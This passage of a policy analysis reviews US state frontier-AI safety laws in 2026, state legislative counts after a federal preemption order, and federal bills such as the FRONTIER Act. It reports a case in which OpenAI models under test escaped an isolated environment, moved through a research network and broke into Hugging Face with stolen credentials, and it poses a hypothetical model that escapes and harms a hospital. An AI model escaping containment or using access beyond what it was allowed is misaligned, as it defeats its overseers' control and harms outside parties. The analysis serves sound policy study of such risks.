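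The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

The act also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

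### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's did. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the technology industry had pressed for changes. Hochul signed the bill on December 19 after legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

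The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident as California's law. Its rules on frameworks are nearly the same too, but New York requires the company to describe its practices "in detail". The biggest difference is that New York requires faster reporting, within 72 hours of when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

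Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners with the office every two years, and must pay a share of its costs. Unlike Cal OES, the office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

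New York's final law has no whistleblower protection and no outside audit requirement, although earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois passed its law after Trump's order, with Republican support. The state Senate approved SB 315 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House approved it 110 to 0 on May 27. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists eleven Republican sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers. Senator Edly-Allen filed the first of her four amendments only 16 days before the House vote, which left opponents little time to organize. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

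Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and definition of an incident as the California and New York laws. It has New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties, and whistleblower protection much like California's. Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. They must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day if the statement is missing or false.

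Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. That delay should matter little, because the same companies already have to publish one for California.

The audit requirement is new and also starts in 2028. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates them. Levy is closer to the text when he writes that the auditor reviews whether developers are complying with their own policies.

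Suppose a company's framework says it will test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon and hold back any that scores above 60. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test before release, the score was within the limit, and a manager with real authority signed off. But the act does not require the auditor to assess whether 60 is a safe limit or whether the test is any good. A company could therefore follow a careless framework perfectly and get a clean report even if its model is dangerous.

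Even so, the Illinois audit makes up for a weakness in California's SB 53. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the state's attorney general has no routine way to detect violations and mostly depends on whistleblowers. The Illinois auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

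The company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payments that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. State officials can't easily check for leniency because the act gives them only the redacted report.

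### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer learn that one of their models escaped their control over the weekend. It shut down computers at a hospital, which injured a patient. The model is still running on outside servers and could disrupt other hospitals. People in all three states use the model. Because the developer lost control of it and someone got hurt, this is a critical safety incident under each law.

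| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning to the police or another suitable authority | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. |
| Report to the state | Tuesday, March 16 | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

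The company can meet every deadline by sending one report to all four offices by Thursday morning. All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of the laws requires the company to tell the public, and all three exempt the reports from public records requests.

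The deadlines differ more if the facts are uncertain. If the engineers have good reason on Monday to think their model was responsible but confirm it only a week later, a report is still due in New York and Illinois by Thursday, March 4. In California, the 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, and it could argue that this happened on March 8.

If the hospital had switched to backup systems in time and nobody had been hurt, the company would probably not have to report the escape to any of the three states. Something similar happened in SB 53's first year.

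### The breach that California's law missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected this environment to the outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

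The state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests that the damage came near a billion dollars, so the only rule that might have applied is the one on models that deceive their developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state could have argued that the rule applied, but it would have had to show that the models used deception and did not merely exploit a flaw.

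OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the breach anyway. The gap matters more for companies that would prefer not to disclose a breach. New York and Illinois have the same gap because they use the same definition, although New York's office may be able to narrow it by requiring more reports. California's Department of Technology must suggest updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not among them, so the legislature would have to change that definition itself.

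It apparently had not done so by November, when *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that California still needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. The report supports the law's general approach. Several of its contributors have since taken jobs with organizations that have a stake in the law, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

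### Filings and enforcement in 2026

No public record shows whether any developer filed an incident report under SB 53 in 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries. The office may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but they can be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The office's first yearly report, with anonymous totals, is due in January 2027. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe or the law defined incidents too narrowly.

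California appears to have brought no enforcement case under SB 53 either. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February that he was building a program to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The investigation he described concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover.

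According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's AI safety law in December 2025. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. That August, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" and asked California to align its rules with national and global standards.

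By the following spring, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI's federal plans probably explain part of the change. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that on June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main rules of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Three similar state laws are a useful model for a company with that goal. Congress has taken up the idea, and one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three laws, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

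After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might gain an advantage over smaller rivals. A year earlier, the company had written that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". It is fair to suspect this of any large company that asks for regulation, but SB 53 mostly spares small firms. Stricter rules would therefore hurt start-ups only if legislators also lowered the revenue threshold or extended the new duties to smaller developers.

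### Is three times too many?

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's law adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state rules. Developers will have to deal with offices in three states, two of which charge fees, and Illinois requires an audit that California and New York do not.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the U.S. AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The texts of the laws support this view. In the hospital example, the duplicated work is mostly sending one report to more addresses, a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The audit will cost more, but it is an added requirement,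 not duplicated work.

The states also prepared for federal rules. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equally strict federal standard, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act if that standard also requires independent audits.

### Should states handle national security risks?

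Biological weapons and large cyberattacks are usually federal concerns, and the White House cited national security in opposing Utah's failed bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state rules on frontier AI. Brennen notes that the government has also restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison only partly supports a state law, because although states license drivers, the federal government certifies aircraft.

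A better reply is that the laws do not interfere with federal powers. Like Utah's bill, they exclude lawful federal activity and allow redactions for national security. States may also share incident reports with federal officials. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. States also have an obvious interest in hearing about disasters that their emergency services would have to handle.

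Critics are right about two practical problems. State officials usually can't see the classified intelligence that would help them judge whether a model gives an enemy something new. Each additional office that stores confidential accounts of dangerous capabilities also increases the risk of a leak, even though the laws restrict who may read the assessments of internal use.

### Are the duties too weak?

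Other critics think the laws demand too little. SB 53 originally required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them, leaving a bill that was more "trust" than "verify", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A California Legislature analysis shows that late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. He later argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the whistleblower protections had become too narrow.

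A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that could have to pay it. Companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks may be a bigger weakness. A company that no longer wants to keep a safety promise can delete it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company can break only the promises it makes.

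Defenders answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies that could once quietly drop a voluntary promise now have to explain themselves in public, and they break the law if they mislead people about their risks. That should put some pressure on companies that care about their reputations, but less on a company that openly states low standards and keeps to them.

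Wiener's view seems to have shifted. In July he told KQED that the law was strong, though he did not consider the work done. By September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill, according to Pho. In a statement from Wiener's office, he, Didech and Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, also called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They had to rely on a request because none of the three laws lets an official block a model's release for being dangerous.

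### Connecticut and Massachusetts

Connecticut adopted only one part of the California model. In 2026 it enacted whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers, but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits, according to Brennen. The protections cost companies very little and may expose a hidden danger. But they depend on an employee noticing the problem and risking her career to report it, and she has fewer violations to report because Connecticut does not require the company to have a safety plan.

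Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill closer to California's. CSIS lists it, along with one in Michigan, among state proposals that focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The Massachusetts bill was still pending in early July 2026 and had apparently not become law by late October, when AEI counted only California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws.

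## Did the order slow the states?

By July 1, 2026, when most legislatures had finished for the year, states had enacted 109 AI laws. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, published that count alongside his figures for the same date in 2025. He counts data center laws separately. Comparing the two years is the best available test of whether Trump's order slowed the states.

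| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 | 10% fewer |
| States that enacted them | 39 | 29 | 26% fewer |
| AI laws per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.8 | 21% more |
| Data center laws | 27 | 28 | 4% more |

The number of laws supports the claim that states kept legislating despite the order better than the number of states does. Twenty-nine states passed 109 AI laws, compared with the roughly 90 they would have passed at the 2025 rate per state. Either the active states became more active, or the states that dropped out usually pass only a law or two. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have limited how many states acted without dramatically reducing the total number of laws.

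### Four legislatures that did not meet

Some of the drop comes from the calendar, because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's post *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) said early in the year that this "should not be overlooked", because Montana, Nevada and Texas had considered many AI and privacy bills in 2025.

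Texas alone may explain nearly all of the fall in the number of laws. In 2025 it considered 41 bills on the five most common AI subjects and enacted more than a quarter of them, or at least 11, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*. The governor had to act on that session's bills by June 22, so these laws fall within the July 2025 count. Subtracting 11 leaves 110 AI laws passed by the other 49 states by July 2025, against 109 a year later. This correction is rough because AEI and Brennen may not count the same laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) also lists two laws from Nevada, and removing those as well would put 2025 slightly behind 2026.

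The legislative calendar accounts for less of the fall in the number of states that acted. If all four states without a regular session in 2026 were among the 39 that had acted by July 2025, excluding them leaves a drop from 35 states to 29, or 17%. If only Texas and Nevada were among the 39, the drop is from 37 to 29, or 22%.

Of the 21 states with no AI law by July 1, ten were still in session and four had not met. The other seven legislatures had adjourned without enacting one, though a governor may still have had a bill to sign. Brennen does not name the seven.

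Even before Trump signed the order, Brennen's center saw reasons why 2026 might be slower. In its annual review, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues expected many states to keep pursuing AI laws aggressively. But they noted that some states, such as North Carolina and Oregon, have shorter sessions in even-numbered years, and that legislators also need time to campaign. They added that Trump's opposition to state AI laws might lead some Republican states to slow down. The election-year calendar and Trump's opposition could each produce a dip like the one in Brennen's figures, so the dip alone can't show which mattered more.

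### Party control and broadband money

If the order deterred states, it should have had more effect on those with Republican leaders, who have more reason to want the president's goodwill, and on those with large BEAD grants, which have more to lose. Brennen looked for both patterns.

He found that 61% of Republican trifectas, states where the party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, had enacted an AI law by July 1, compared with 69% of Democratic trifectas. With 23 Republican and 16 Democratic trifectas in 2026, that works out to 14 and 11 states. But the legislatures of three Republican trifectas, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, did not meet. Among the 20 whose legislatures met, 14 acted, or 70%, about the same as the Democratic share. States with divided government were slower, with only 4 of 11 having acted, perhaps because both parties have to agree before anything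 passes.

A partisan gap may still appear in the full-year figures. California and Massachusetts, both Democratic, were among the states still in session in July, and California's new laws in September raised the Democratic share to at least 12 of 16.

The broadband figures don't reliably show that the threat worked, because California alone can reverse the comparison. The average state with a new AI law had $742.2 million in BEAD funding, and the average state without one had $920.9 million. California, whose allocation is about $1.86 billion, had not yet enacted an AI law by July 1. Brennen wrote that once it did, the averages would be $873.7 million for states with AI laws and $779.6 million for states without them.

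He seems to have switched those two numbers. The 29 states with laws had about $21.5 billion among them. Adding California's $1.86 billion and dividing by 30 gives $779.6 million, and the 20 remaining states then average $873.7 million. For his printed result to be right, California's allocation would have to be about $4.7 billion. Counting California among the states with laws cuts the gap roughly in half, from $179 million to $94 million, but states without AI laws still have more money on average.

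Most of the remaining difference comes from Texas, whose legislature did not meet and whose allocation, about $3.3 billion, is the largest in the country. Without the four states that had no session, the averages are about $780 million for states with AI laws and $812 million for states without them. That difference is too small to be meaningful when allocations range from about $100 million to over $3 billion. Total BEAD funding is also a crude measure of the threat, since the order affects only the money left over after construction.

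So neither party nor money predicts which states acted. That counts against the idea that the order frightened the most exposed states, but it doesn't rule out a milder pressure that affected every state about equally.

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many AI laws states passed in 2025 run from 20 to 159, mainly because trackers define an AI law differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It leaves out hundreds of others that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support job training or create task forces. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes task forces, budget items, and bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), cited in Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory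 Leader*, fall somewhere in between.

| Who counted | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 in 42 states | 20 |
| NCSL | More than 1,000 in all 50 states | About 100 in 38 states |
| MultiState | 1,208 in all 50 states | 145 |
| Brennen's center | Not given | 159 in 46 states |

Counts also depend on when they were made. NCSL's count of 38 states is probably from the middle of the year, since it is so close to Brennen's count of 39 for July 1. MultiState counted 136 laws in November 2025, 144 in its year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and 145 later. Even trackers that set out to count the same thing can differ widely. NCSL counted 589 private-sector bills in 2025, nearly three times as many as the Future of Privacy Forum did.

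Counts of bills introduced are the largest and the least informative. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills become law, and in New York and several other states, legislators often introduce two matching bills to enact one law. In 21 states, bills that hadn't passed by the end of 2025 expired, so some of the "new" bills of 2026 were reintroduced from the year before. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a paper for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, contrasts the 1,200 bills that David Sacks often cites with the few laws that directly regulate AI companies.

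Still, the order did not discourage legislators from introducing AI bills. By March 20 they had introduced more than 800 in 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to NCSL figures in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). By August the total was over 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said Republicans were among those introducing more bills, in Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). But introducing a bill does not put a state's grants at risk unless the bill passes.

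The share of state AI bills that became law was already falling before Trump signed the order. By MultiState's figures, states enacted 16% of their AI bills in 2024 and 12% in 2025. More bills and slightly fewer laws would mean that the share fell again, but that alone wouldn't show that the order caused the drop.

### Laws that bind companies

Trump objects to burdens on AI companies, but most state AI laws put none on them. Of the 136 laws MultiState found by November 2025, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or share them. Another 19 applied only to government, and 26 required nothing of anyone. Only 26 placed specific duties on private developers or businesses that use AI.

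The order could therefore have had a large effect on the laws it targeted while hardly changing the total. If it had stopped five of those 26 laws, companies would have had 19% fewer new laws to follow, but the overall count would have fallen by less than 4%.

Nobody has published the same breakdown for 2026. Partial evidence suggests that laws binding companies became more common. The 14 chatbot laws and at least six health insurance laws from the first half of the year are nearly as many as MultiState found on all subjects in almost eleven months of 2025. But a few laws may be counted in both groups, and MultiState might classify some of them differently.

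If the order discouraged states from passing AI laws, the effect would probably be strongest for laws on frontier models. Early in 2026, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills on catastrophic risks, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. Only Illinois enacted one. One state in six is about the rate at which ordinary bills pass.

### Did the order change the subjects?

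Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork* (2026) took Brennen's figures to mean that Trump's efforts "likely altered" the types of bills that states passed, but not the number. Brennen, who is more cautious, found that states of both parties had shifted toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. He notes that the order says Congress should leave state laws on child safety and data centers alone, but he thinks both topics would have drawn a lot of attention anyway. He thinks the exemptions may have softened the order's chilling effect by showing legislators where they were safer.

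Much of this shift began before the order. Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that in 2025 states were already moving away from laws on algorithmic discrimination and toward transparency, consumer protection and companion chatbots. Legislators introduced dozens of broad discrimination bills that year, and every one failed. The researchers attribute this partly to the administration's campaign against diversity programs, so the administration may have influenced the states by means other than the order. The Associated Press gives more of the credit to governors, who vetoed or derailed early bills they thought were too hard on the industry.

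Worry about children is enough to explain most of the chatbot laws. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, after parents began to blame chatbots for their children's deaths, and other states could respond to the same complaints by copying those laws. The order may have made such a law easier for Republican legislators to vote for. Eight states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers passed one in 2026, and none had in 2025. But the order's effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary spread of a popular idea from state to state.

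The number of data center laws barely changed, but their content shifted from tax breaks toward limits and charges. Rising electricity bills are a simpler explanation for this shift than anything in the order. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that ballot measures to curb data centers passed by wide margins in November 2026. Trump's exemption for data centers was presumably not why voters supported the measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily. The votes and the poll came after most of the legislative sessions, so they show that the worry was widespread by the fall, but not how strong it was in the winter, when legislators chose their bills.

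The theory that states legislated where the order let them fits consumer protection least well. The order does not exempt consumer protection laws, yet states passed more of them, including rules for insurers and limits on dynamic pricing. The White House did say it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press. That may have reassured legislators, but the description is so broad that almost any state law could qualify.

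### What two years can show

The order applied to all fifty states on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison and can only compare 2026 with 2025. Many other things changed between the two years, and states were already under federal pressure in 2025, when the House proposed its moratorium in May. Babwah Brennen and colleagues think the moratorium effort "kick-started" some Democratic states' attempts to pass strong laws, including New York's RAISE Act. If they are right, federal pressure increases the number of laws in some states and reduces it in others, and a national total would not show either effect.

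Brennen's totals rule out a collapse, because a threat that had stopped most state lawmaking would be obvious in them, but they can't rule out that growth would have continued without the order. MultiState's count rose by 46% from 2024 to 2025, and if states had been heading for another large increase, a flat year would be a loss for supporters of state regulation. However, the four legislatures that did not meet in 2026 did not meet in 2024 either, and by July 2026 states had already passed more AI laws on Brennen's count than MultiState found in all of 2024.

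The totals also don't show what happened to individual bills. Utah passed other AI laws, so it counts as a state that acted, although the White House helped to stop its most ambitious bill. A sponsor who weakened a bill to avoid trouble, or never introduced it, would not affect the figures. Measuring the order's influence would require following a sample of bills through several sessions, asking legislators why they changed or dropped them, and allowing for the possibility that some would use Trump as an excuse.

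### After July

Apparently no one had published a full-year count for 2026 by December 5. Brennen's center usually publishes one in December. States enacted 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025 and would need 50 in the second half of 2026 to match the 2025 total of 159. California and Illinois have enacted some since July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe Governor Newsom acting on "a wave of tech bills" in September, though many were not about AI.

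Fewer states will almost certainly enact AI laws in 2026 than in 2025, when 46 did. If all ten legislatures still at work in July pass at least one, the total will be 39, plus any state where a governor signed a leftover bill or a special session took up AI.

The newest national survey comes from an industry group, CCIA (2026), which announced its yearly report on December 1. It said that nearly every state with a session in 2026 had introduced AI legislation, but the announcement gives no total of laws enacted. CCIA wants a single national approach, so it has reason to stress how much the states are doing, but its account matches Gluck's and the bill counts. CCIA expects the states to continue in 2027, when the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet again.

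## Congress and the midterm elections, March to December 2026

An act of Congress can displace state AI laws, which Trump's order cannot do. In 2026 members of both parties drafted bills to do so. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the main bills included federal rules to replace the states' own. None had become law by early December.

### The White House framework

Trump's order had told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law. On March 20, the White House released the result, a four-page "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Nelson Mullins, *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). It has seven objectives, ranging from protecting children to training workers (Steptoe, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*). The recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial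 Intelligence*, 2026).

The White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Under its proposal, states would no longer be able to regulate how companies develop AI models, or penalize a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over data centers, and their rules for the government's own use of AI.

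"Undue burdens" has the same weakness as the similar phrase in the Senate's 2025 moratorium, because somebody has to decide which burdens are undue. The part on liability is clearer, at least in simple cases. If a criminal used a model to write malware, a state could punish the criminal but not the developer. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm is a harder case, since no third party has broken the law.

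Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that technology companies praised the proposal for limiting developer liability and not creating a new federal agency to write AI rules. It also warned that a lack of consensus in Congress could cause the effort to fail. State legislators in California, New York and Colorado, whose laws were at risk, criticized the framework the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

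Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, had released her own 300-page draft two days earlier. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would write Trump's executive orders on AI into law. It also covers consumer safety, children, online platform liability and intellectual property, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about how close the draft was to the framework. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) called it the clearest example of how the framework could become a statute, while Steptoe found its requirements for companies significantly more prescriptive than the framework. Stricter requirements are consistent with Blackburn's objection that the moratorium offered no federal protections to replace the state ones.

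Democrats had little reason to accept either text. Senator Schatz had introduced a bill to prohibit federal preemption of state AI laws. House Democratic leaders said Congress should learn from states and cities instead of imposing blanket moratoriums, according to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*. The article predicted Democrats might negotiate over narrow subjects such as child safety but would resist a broad override.

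### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (House of Representatives, 2026) combines safety rules for frontier models with many smaller measures, including higher penalties for fraud committed with AI, grants for AI education and protection for whistleblowers.

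The draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). "Development" meant what a company does to a model before making it available, including choosing the goals of training, carrying out the training, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is available. They would also have kept their generally applicable laws, and injured people could still have sued under common law.

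A state could therefore have required a chatbot to remind children that it is not human, but could not have told the developer how to train the underlying model. Some laws would have been hard to classify, such as Adam's Law in California, which requires companies to assess a new chatbot's risks to children before they release it. The state could have called this a rule about offering a product, and a company could have called it a rule about development. Trump's order had exempted child safety from the preemption it requested, but the June draft had no such exemption.

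In return, Congress would have regulated the developers itself. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have needed an audit every six months by a private "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

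The test for "good enough" was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each was. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than $10 billion. The test requires the auditor to judge the risk itself, which Illinois's audit does not. But it could let a very useful model pass with a risk that many people would find unacceptable, and nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk.

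The audit requirement and the ban on state laws would both have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew them or leave the subject to the states again.

The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called the arrangement "cooperative federalism", because state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. It compared the draft to the Clean Air Act and COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy.

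### Why the June draft failed

Opponents had organized before they saw the text. On May 21, a coalition that had fought preemption for a year wrote to Trahan that it was "deeply troubled" by her talks with Obernolte. In the letter, published by Tech Oversight (2026), the coalition noted her strong past support for its campaign and urged her to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their leaders had already opposed blanket moratoriums, and the draft included one on state rules for AI development, though it also included federal rules. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected too. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft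 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Many Republicans in the states also objected. On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption of state laws. They warned that the freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

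The draft preserved laws of general applicability, so a general privacy law would have survived, though a privacy rule written only for AI training data would have been in more danger. State legislators therefore overstated the draft's effect when they warned Trahan that a federal framework could gut consumer protections in Massachusetts, including data privacy laws. Their complaint about the three-year freeze is stronger. If a new problem in training had appeared in the first year, states could not have acted on it and would have depended on Congress, which had not yet passed a general AI law.

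The sponsors had asked for comments in an article published with the draft, so they could change the draft without abandoning their plan. Seven weeks later they introduced a much narrower bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It keeps the rules on catastrophic risk and drops most of the rest. The bill text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies by what they earn and spend over three years:

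| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organization to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

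The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws mostly exempt. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in development spending over three years would count as large, but California, New York and Illinois impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The bill would also require reports of some incidents that state laws don't cover. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach at Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes a statement by Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who cited an escape of this kind that same week as a reason for the bill.

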